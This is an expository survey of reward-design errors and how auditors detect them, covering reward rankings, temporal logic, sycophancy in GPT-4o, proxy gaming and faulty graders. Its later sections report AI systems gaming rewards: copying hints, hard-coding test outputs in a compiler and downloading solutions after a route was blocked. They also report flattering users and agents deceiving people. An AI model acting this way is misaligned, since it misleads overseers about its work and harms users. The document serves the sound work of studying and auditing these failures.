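Someone who can't judge a reward function may still be able to judge behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used this to define the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several things the agent might do, and a program ranks them again by their return. If $P$ pairs come in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ pairs in opposite orders, then without ties the coefficient is

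$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.$

It is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

In their example, a car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 points on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. The four options (safe trip, staying parked, crash and gamble) make six pairs. The reward function agrees with most people on five and disagrees on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

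The same comparison would have exposed the error in P25's reward function. Anyone who knows that the goal is to avoid hunger will rank a successful trip to the food above 28 steps of drinking, but P25's numbers produce the opposite order. The person doesn't need to know how a learning algorithm works, or even see the four numbers.

Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning, using the same food-and-water task. The participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions, guided by a ranking of 12 example runs. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranking, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they also had a chart of where the rankings differed. They also reported less mental effort when they had the coefficient.

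These are large improvements for an aid that takes so little effort, but the study simplified the problem in some respects. Nobody had to write a reward function. The ranking came from the task's true score rather than an expert, so it contained no errors, and the study didn't count the time an expert would need to produce one. The coefficient also treats every pair alike. A reward function that gets one pair out of six wrong scores 0.67 whether that pair involves two slightly different routes or risking a crash, so it is worth checking which pairs it gets wrong.

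### Misreading temporal logic

Some objectives are formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. Engineers have long used it to check computer systems and now also use it to plan what robots do. Its main terms are "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misread it. The researchers became interested in the question after attending a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

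Students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew the logic did translation exercises. When translating a formula into English, the students got 23% to 24% wrong and the researchers 15%. When they had to write the formula themselves, as the writer of an objective does, the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%.

The most common error in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose the cleaning robot must go to its charging dock in the step after its bin becomes full. The correct formula is

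$\text{always}(\text{full} \Rightarrow \text{next}(\text{docked})).$

Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment. If the bin is empty when the robot starts, the robot satisfies the formula whatever it does for the rest of the day. English speakers understand that the instruction "if the bin is full, go to the dock" holds all day. People may carry this rule over from English, where it works, to a language where it fails.

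Many students also misread "until". In this logic, "the brush runs until the floor is clean" requires the floor to become clean at some point. The students thought the brush could run forever without the floor becoming clean.

Greenman and colleagues distinguish a misconception, which is a wrong idea, from an error, which could also come from tiredness or a slip. To tell them apart, they had 11 students explain their reasoning aloud. They also wrote a guide to the recurring errors. In a final test, two researchers independently used the guide to label 28 formulas, and their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Thomas and colleagues reached only 0.546 before discussion when they sorted faults in reinforcement-learning programs, perhaps because short exercises with known right answers are easier to label.

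An auditor can sometimes spot a writer's misconception in a correct formula. In "the brush runs until the floor is clean, and eventually the floor is clean," the first part already implies the second. The repetition suggests that the writer misunderstands "until" and may have left out a similar clause in another formula that needed one. To confirm an error, the auditor needs a plain-English statement of what the writer meant, or a few example sequences marked as acceptable or not. A second reader is a weaker check than it seems, because experts can share a misreading, as the audience at the talk did.

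Changing the language can help more than warning its users. Some students misread "after" in one version of the logic because of its ordinary English meaning. The researchers renamed it "next_state" for later students, and the data suggest that this helped.

### Automated trial and error

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. A model writes several reward functions, a program trains an agent with each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. In one run from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The agent trained with the best function succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained with the worst never succeeded.

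The researchers also examined 30 common design choices in building such systems, such as how much of the earlier results to show the model. Only four clearly helped across the tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that choices based on intuition often fail to carry over to other tasks and methods, so the people who build these systems seem to make rule-based mistakes too.

Some of these systems contain an automatic version of the ranking check. One called CARD keeps records of earlier attempts and tests whether a new reward function ranks the successes above the failures. A person or program still has to decide which attempts succeeded, and many systems do this by using the score that comes with the benchmark, which is the rule that failed in CoastRunners.

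The recipe also failed on two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained agents, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. To check that the training wasn't to blame, the researchers wrote simple programs that hopped along backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In another task, a robot scratched a simulated patient's itch and scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

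Watching the result would have been enough for the boat, but it isn't always enough here. Two people rated whether the agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings matched the benchmark scores fairly well for simple arm movements (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for caring for a patient (0.36), since a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. An AI judge that sees the same video lacks this information too. At one stage, the AI judge in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* was scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when they looked at the clips themselves. They recommend giving such judges the measurements that matter, such as speed or force, but a person must first work out which ones matter.

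## Knowledge-based mistakes: false beliefs about the task or about what people want

An engineer who doesn't know that a care robot's grip can hurt a patient will leave force out of the reward function, and also out of the comments, the design note and the tests. These will all be consistent with each other and with what the engineer meant to write, so comparing them, or collecting more documents from the same engineer, won't reveal the mistake. Rule-based mistakes also leave the documents consistent, but many people make the same ones, so an auditor can learn to look for them. This is harder with a false belief, which may be peculiar to one project.

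The false belief can be about the environment, as when the cleaning robot's owner thinks the lid of the bin is locked. It can be about how the system will learn, as when the owner expects that a habit trained in the kitchen won't carry over to other rooms. It can also be about what people want, as when the owner thinks the family wants an empty floor, but the children want their half-built toy railway left where it is. The robot can test the first belief by trying the lid, but it can't find out what the children want by exploring the house.

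### A false picture of the environment

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who wants a robot to end up in a safe state. The robot can press one of two switches. One leads to the safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can't act again afterwards. The supervisor mistakenly believes that the left switch is the safe one and gives it more points than the right one, so the robot presses it and ends up in the unsafe state.

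In their terms, a reward function is "human-sufficient" if every behaviour the supervisor thinks the robot might choose would meet the supervisor's expectations, judged by the supervisor's own picture of the environment. It is misspecified if at least one of the best behaviours in the real environment fails to meet them. Here the supervisor will accept a reward function only if

$r_{\text{left}} > r_{\text{right}},$

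but the robot will reach the safe state reliably only if

$r_{\text{right}} > r_{\text{left}}.$

No reward function meets both conditions. If a colleague supplied one that worked, the supervisor would think it was wrong. Inverse reward design looks for a single true reward that holds in both the supervisor's picture and the real environment, and Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that this can be a mistake. The expectation that the robot will end up safe does hold in both.

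The impossibility depends on what the reward function can refer to. In this example, it can give points only for the two switches. If the supervisor could give a point for arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would be right in both pictures, because it wouldn't refer to either switch. This is a good reason to reward outcomes where possible. Rewarding outcomes doesn't help with dangers that the supervisor thinks are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table, because people tend not to mention them.

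In Mechergui and Sreedharan's method, the robot infers the supervisor's expectations from the reward function. The method assumes that the robot knows both the real environment and the supervisor's picture of it. The robot works out the best behaviours in the supervisor's picture. If any of these enters a room, the supervisor can't mind the robot going there, or they would have rejected the reward function. If none of them enters the room, it might be forbidden. If all of them do, the supervisor might want the robot to go there. The robot then looks for a plan in the real house that avoids every room that might be forbidden and visits every room that might be required. It asks questions only if no such plan exists.

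Suppose the owner rewards the robot for reaching its dock and thinks the only way there is through the kitchen, but the kitchen is locked, so the robot has to go through the study. The robot asks whether it needs to visit the kitchen and whether it needs to avoid the study. If the owner says no to both, the robot goes through the study.

In tests on five kinds of small grid world, the robot asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the kind and size of the grid, and never violated an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between about one and six expectations. That comparison is a little unfair, because the simplified version couldn't ask questions, which is the new method's main advantage. The answers to the robot's questions also came from a program that was always right.

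False beliefs about the environment are often the easiest knowledge-based mistakes to find, because they can be tested. An auditor rarely has a full description of what the writer believed about the environment, but for the two switches, a comment such as "left is safe" would be enough. Anyone with access to the environment can press the left switch in a test and see what happens.

### Summaries that copied the article

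The OpenAI team that accidentally flipped the sign of a reward in 2019 also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The team used the same method as for the cheerful text, and the main models learned from 60,000 choices by labellers. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. OpenAI reports that the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, as the table shows. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 summaries from each set.

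| Who or what wrote the summaries | Sentences not in the source: news | Sentences not in the source: Reddit | Accurate: news | Accurate: Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7% | 98.9% | – | – |
| Original GPT-2 | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on labellers' choices | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on people's summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
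| GPT-2 trained on both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Copying had an advantage, since the summaries in the model's own words were mostly false. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the labellers' choices. They also strongly preferred the copies to summaries written by people, though the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI attributes this preference to labellers wanting to work quickly, which they can do by choosing any summary that copies.

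This looks like a false belief about people. The researchers expected the labellers' choices to reflect the quality of the summaries, but the choices partly reflected how easy the summaries were to check. It would have been a lapse if someone had planned to mention copying in the instructions and forgotten, but there is no sign of that in the account.

More ratings from the same labellers would have made the model look excellent. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that the model has learned to please those labellers. They found the problem by counting copied sentences, which a program can do, and by reading the output themselves.

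The researchers also measured how often people agreed about the best of four samples, but these figures would have been a poor warning. On the Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labellers 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the labellers even less, 38% of the time, on writing cheerful text, a task that went well.

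### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what happened.

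The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main signal, and each of two new signals favours the flattering answer by 0.6. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.4, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

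Before the release, OpenAI's usual automatic evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the test results against the testers' unease, and it released the model because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

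The A/B test added less evidence than it appeared to because, like the thumbs-up button, it measured whether users liked the model at the time. A model trained to earn approval could be expected to do well on it. Only the expert testers judged the model by a different standard, their understanding of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. No release test was based on the Model Spec, even though it explicitly discourages sycophancy and an auditor could have found the problem by checking a sample of conversations against it.

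OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, so the error wasn't simply ignorance of what users need. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It may have made a knowledge-based mistake by falsely believing that users' immediate reactions would show whether the model was good for them. Or it may have made a rule-based mistake, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and the team may have relied on that rule where it failed. We can't tell which from the statement.

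### Whether people reward flattery

One experiment supports the idea that people can like an answer that is bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Nobody checked who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. But the effects on conviction and willingness to repair were larger in a companion experiment with invented users whom an online crowd had judged to be in the wrong.

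Believing that people always prefer flattery would be another mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large sets of human choices between AI answers. In Anthropic's set, the preferred answer agreed more with the user in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers, and only 1.5 for Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

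The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preferences people report therefore depend on who they are, what they see and how they are asked. A company that believes its users want agreement may have learned this from one unrepresentative group.

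A well-meant rubric can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using a language model as the grader. Rubrics that emphasised a value such as supportiveness or empathy produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played it down. The researchers had picked values likely to do this, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, a designer who adds "be supportive" to a rubric could easily be unaware that it will lead the grader to reward agreement.

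### Goblins and a playful personality

ChatGPT learned to mention goblins from a reward whose designers held a false belief about what it would teach. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's researchers traced the habit. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

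The number rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins were. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, one of them called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, that is a rate about 78 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT:

$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78.$

This still didn't identify the cause, because the Nerdy personality's instruction to use playful language might have produced the mentions of goblins without any fault in the training. The researchers therefore took outputs from reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others for the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

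They then had to explain why goblins also appeared for users who hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality. They tracked how often goblins were mentioned during training, and the rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction. Training had applied the reward only with the instruction, but the habit had spread to responses without it. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 turned up many more goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, though most of those mentions were legitimate.

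OpenAI says it rewarded the creatures "unknowingly". The designers meant to reward playfulness and did so, which makes this a mistake rather than a slip. It was probably knowledge-based, although OpenAI doesn't say what the designers expected the reward to favour or whether they expected its effects to stay within one personality.

No evaluation score had dropped. The investigation worked because "goblin" is a rare word that a program can count, and because most ChatGPT users were using other personalities, which provided a comparison. If the same reward had made the model slightly overconfident, there would have been no single word to search for, and users might not have found the change strange enough to report.

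### Stronger agents and the same objective

A writer may also wrongly believe that an objective is safe because it worked with the last agent. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested what happens as agents grow stronger by training neural networks of different sizes on its nine faulty proxies. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows whether the true reward fell and whether behaviour changed suddenly at some size.

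| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for accelerating too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
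| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin doses | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the third of these cases, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and got a reward for high average speed. Small networks let the cars join, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all eleven travel at 27 metres per second. If it stays where it is, the ten travel at 30, and the average over all eleven cars is

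$\frac{10 \times 30 + 0}{11} \approx 27.3.$

The average speed is higher, but the people in the eleventh car never get home.

A designer who had checked the proxy beforehand might well have approved it, because in most of the tasks it rose and fell with the true reward, both early in training and afterwards. The agents still found behaviour that raised the proxy and lowered the true reward. Some of the changes were sudden, which made them hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

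The insulin example also shows that whether an objective is faulty depends on what people value. The "faulty" proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, which a patient with little money might put first. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Many patients and doctors would consider the proxy the better objective.

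The researchers also tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward. They gave a detector one agent that people had checked and found acceptable, and the detector measured how differently other agents behaved. Of the 74 other agents, 38 were problematic. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. The three detectors scored as high as 89% on some tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one. The detector that did best on the COVID-19 task, with 88%, scored 57% on one of the traffic tasks. Such detectors respond to unusual behaviour, which could also be an improvement, and someone must first decide which agent to trust.

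Later results on capability are more mixed. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, which narrowed the gap between the two scores but never closed it. The worst gaps also grew with the size of the program.

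This is consistent with the 2022 result. If a weak model builds parts that don't fit together, the gap will be large even if the model is trying to do the task properly, so the gap measures lack of skill as well as gaming. A stronger model is better at both the real task and finding loopholes, and which matters more depends on the objective. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that they gamed their tasks more afterward. A successful test with one agent is therefore weak evidence about the next, whether or not the next is stronger.

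### Later outcomes and the people affected

To find a false belief, an observer needs evidence that doesn't depend on that belief, such as later outcomes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. The first learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the second from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the product met their needs. A language model played the customers during training.

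The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 real people, who had requirements such as a television with 8K resolution. The table gives the average results, with satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Assistant trained on | Satisfaction straight away | Satisfaction after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

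A company that collected only immediate ratings would have thought the first assistant slightly better. That assistant had learned to make products sound suitable when they weren't, and customers couldn't tell until they had bought one. Someone who buys a television finds out within a day, but the effects of advice about a marriage or a career may take years to appear, and by then it is hard to tell what the advice contributed.

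Another source is the people affected, but it matters how the auditor asks them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and had then rated answers from 21 language models. Features that the survey hadn't asked about, including length and formatting, were at least as closely linked to the ratings as the paper's text measures of the seven qualities. People who said they valued a quality did tend to favour models that others saw as strong in it, but their statements were a poor guide to which concrete features they would reward. Specific requests were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in other conversations. An auditor checking a belief about users should therefore ask them what was wrong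 with a particular answer, as well as what they value in general.

A different kind of measurement can also help, as the count of copied sentences did, but only if it is independent of the belief in question. SpecBench's hidden tests are independent of the visible ones, but both come from the same specification. The hidden tests can therefore reveal that a database was built badly, but not that the customer needed something else.

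### Whether a language model can supply the reference

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want and regret. A designer might therefore be able to use one as the outside reference, and learn that users will press thumbs-up for flattery before training a system on those ratings. There is some evidence for this. Liang and colleagues' assistant improved even though a language model simulated the outcomes it learned from. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, as long as what the assistant tells the customer can't influence the simulation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automatic grader, which decided whether agreement with a user was appropriate, matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 examples.

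However, both models had a lot of help. The shop had a table of product features, so a simulated customer could find out whether a television was suitable, but no such table exists for a quarrel between friends. The grader had a detailed definition of inappropriate agreement and worked examples, both from people who already knew what to look for.

Without such help, models' judgments have often differed from people's. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models a set of posts whose writers an online community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models' answers described the poster as not at fault in 51% of cases. Reward models can also be wrong about what people prefer. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), certain superficial features of an answer, such as wordiness, had an average correlation of +0.36 with these models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models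 tended to favour features that people mildly disliked. A designer who used such a model to check a false belief about users could become more confident in it.

Giving a model more information about a particular user doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when they put a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

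A model can also recognise that an objective is faulty and go on exploiting it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a model on programming tasks with incomplete tests. At intervals, they had it assess a fixed set of answers that passed the tests but failed the task. Early in training, its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct. Later this fell to 14%, and it acknowledged that 74% were wrong. Over the same training run, it submitted more and more such answers. By then the model could identify most of these answers as wrong when asked, but training rewarded it for passing the tests and not for reporting the problem.

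An auditor can avoid that conflict by consulting a separate model that gains nothing from the objective. Its objections take little effort to collect and may point to a belief that nobody on the team had questioned. Its approval is weaker evidence, because it may have been trained on the same kinds of ratings as the system under review. To measure how far to trust it, a company could have it predict which answers users will regret, then ask those users a month later whether they do.

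## Traces left when a system exploits the error

An auditor who can't find an error by reading the objective may find it by watching a system exploit it. Anyone who sees the cleaning robot tip out its bin again and again can tell that something is wrong with the reward. But they have to look at the robot or its logs, because the error doesn't show in the score.

### Reward can rise while correctness falls

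In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model using a deliberately faulty grader. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on automatic checks of correctness.) The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt also included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint. Reward rose during training while correctness fell. By the end, 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions passed the check and 2.2% were correct.

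Suppose a grader never rejects a correct answer. If it accepts a share $p$ of all answers, and a share $q$ of the accepted ones are wrong, then the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. When $p$ rises from 60% to 90% and $q$ rises from 50% to 80%, correctness falls from

$0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18.$

The reward curve shows only $p$, so it looks like steady progress.

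Moya and colleagues also proved that an observer can't detect the problem from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and change to the model. Their argument is similar to the one Everitt and colleagues made about corrupted rewards. The grader gives the same verdicts whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong, so training produces the same record either way.

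The proof applies to an observer whose only information about correctness comes from the grader. Someone who knows the rules for replacing digits can read ten accepted answers and immediately see that they are wrong. The record contains evidence of the error, but an observer needs a separate standard of correctness to recognise it.

Real progress can make people less likely to look for exploits. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with four kinds of loophole, where exploits often appeared alongside genuine improvements at the task. A developer who sees better work in some samples may reasonably assume that the whole rise in reward is genuine.

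### False positives and false negatives

The digit grader's errors were false positives, meaning it accepted wrong answers. A grader can also produce false negatives by rejecting correct ones, for example when it marks "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2".

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as graders more often err by accepting wrong answers, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

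If these errors strike at random, their effect on training depends mainly on

$J = 1 - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{correct}).$

$J$ is how much more reward a correct answer earns on average than a wrong one, when acceptance is worth 1. It is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. A smaller $J$ mostly slows learning, at least while it stays above zero. In one study, a model trained with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Other models tolerated far fewer reversed rewards.

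Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful than random errors, which reward a different wrong answer each time. In one controlled experiment, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", so the same trick was rewarded every time. The trained model's accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the trick worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it.

False positives can leave an obvious trace. After training with one language-model grader, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which looks suspicious even to someone who doesn't understand the task. False negatives can leave traces too. One grader was rejecting correct answers in English, so the model learned to get credit for honest work by answering in Chinese. An auditor who finds a strange habit should therefore check for both kinds of error before blaming the model.

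### When graders share their errors

Adding more graders works well only if their errors are independent. If nine independent graders are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, were together worth only about two independent votes.

A single grader's errors also cluster. If it rejects one correct answer because of its notation, it will probably reject other answers to the same question for the same reason. One study measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of this. By the standard formula for correlated samples, the eight answers contain as much information about the checker's error rate as

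$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$

independent ones. Someone who can afford to check 80 answers should therefore take them from 80 questions instead of ten.

Even independent graders can't correct a false belief in the rubric itself, since they all apply the same rubric.

### Reading the logs

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how to look for exploits during training. They trained a language model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments, each with its own tasks, tools and grader. Every one to three days they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. A program extracted each session's tool results, rewards, errors and reason for ending. The researchers confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the whole run they made 305 fixes in 114 code repositories.

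Some of their checks looked for sequences of events that should never happen. A session should end only once, the environment should accept no results afterward, and every reward should be a finite number. These rules hold for any task, so a program can apply them everywhere. The team also counted sessions lost to technical failures. If a grader crashes and the environment returns a zero, training treats good work as bad, which is a false negative.

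Other checks searched the agents' commands for attempts to read grader files, look up later versions of the code, or download solutions. In one set of coding tasks, the agents could find the official fix in the project's version history. After the team removed the history from another set, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Blocking one route had led agents to use another, and searches for known routes miss any that nobody has anticipated.

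Clusters of identical scores were another clue. In one environment, the agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with a score of exactly 28.74. Different honest attempts would rarely get exactly the same score, but every program that simply printed "error" for each test scored 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest score. This check is less useful for pass/fail tasks, where every score is 0 or 1.

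Finally, the researchers took the three best sessions in each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from the agents' edits, and examined what it did. One agent, which had to write a C compiler, had recorded the right outputs for the practice programs in a table so that its submission could look them up. The designers had expected this and altered the programs before grading, but they changed only names and spacing, which the table didn't depend on. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the submission scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289.

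The table shows what each of these checks can reveal about the writer's error.

| Check | What the auditor needs to know | Errors it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible event sequences | How any session should run | Slips and lapses in the scoring code, such as a forgotten line that closes the session | Bad scoring of a normal session |
| Reads of grader files and outside solutions | Where the answers are | Lapses, such as a file somebody forgot to remove, and false beliefs about what agents can reach | Routes nobody listed |
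| Clusters of identical scores | How honest scores usually vary | Rule-based mistakes, such as counting correct answers when most of the right answers are the same | Exploits with varied scores |
| Reconstruction of the best sessions | What honest work looks like | Any type, including a false belief about how agents will do the task | Exploits with ordinary scores, and faults that honest work shares |

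These checks find faults but often don't show what type of error caused them. A hidden test left in an agent's folder could be there because someone forgot to delete it or because they thought agents couldn't open the folder. Sometimes the code contains further evidence. Zarov and colleagues found a database server, supposedly written from scratch in Rust, that merely started another server written in Python. The environment included a restricted area meant to prevent this, but the restriction had never worked, and the grader had silently run the program without it. The designers had evidently remembered the danger, and probably made a knowledge-based mistake in believing that their protection worked. Swapped arguments, which the researchers list among the causes of wrong grades, look more like slips.

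The team first found many of these kinds of fault by reading the agents' sessions, not by reviewing code, which is a strong reason to audit logs even after careful review. The search for answers also turned up faults in both directions, and 34 environments needed fixes for wrong grading or broken tasks, including tasks that no agent could pass.

### Whether the logs can be trusted

A log is useful only if it records what mattered and the agent can't rewrite it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases in which agents overstepped their limits and deceived people. In 5 of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

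In *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), a separate program signs each of an agent's actions as it happens, to prevent tampering. The grader uses the signed record and the final state of the task, and ignores the agent's own account. In one test, Claude models had to replace a leaked key without opening files that held other services' secrets. In 11 of 24 sessions, the agent opened one of these files while searching the whole project for the key. The agent still replaced the key correctly, so a grader that checked only the result would have found nothing wrong.

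### Budgeting the strong checks

Once the logs show signs of a problem, someone has to check whether the work is correct. A stronger check, such as a full test suite or an expert review, is often available but impractical to apply to every answer.

An auditor can notice a common exploit by checking a small random sample of accepted answers. If a quarter of accepted answers are wrong, the chance that 20 random ones are all correct is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. If only 1% are wrong, that chance is 82%, so the auditor will probably miss the problem.

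Stopping a model from learning the exploit takes more checks. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted each training step to make the errors they caught less likely. The model then answered 95.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer.

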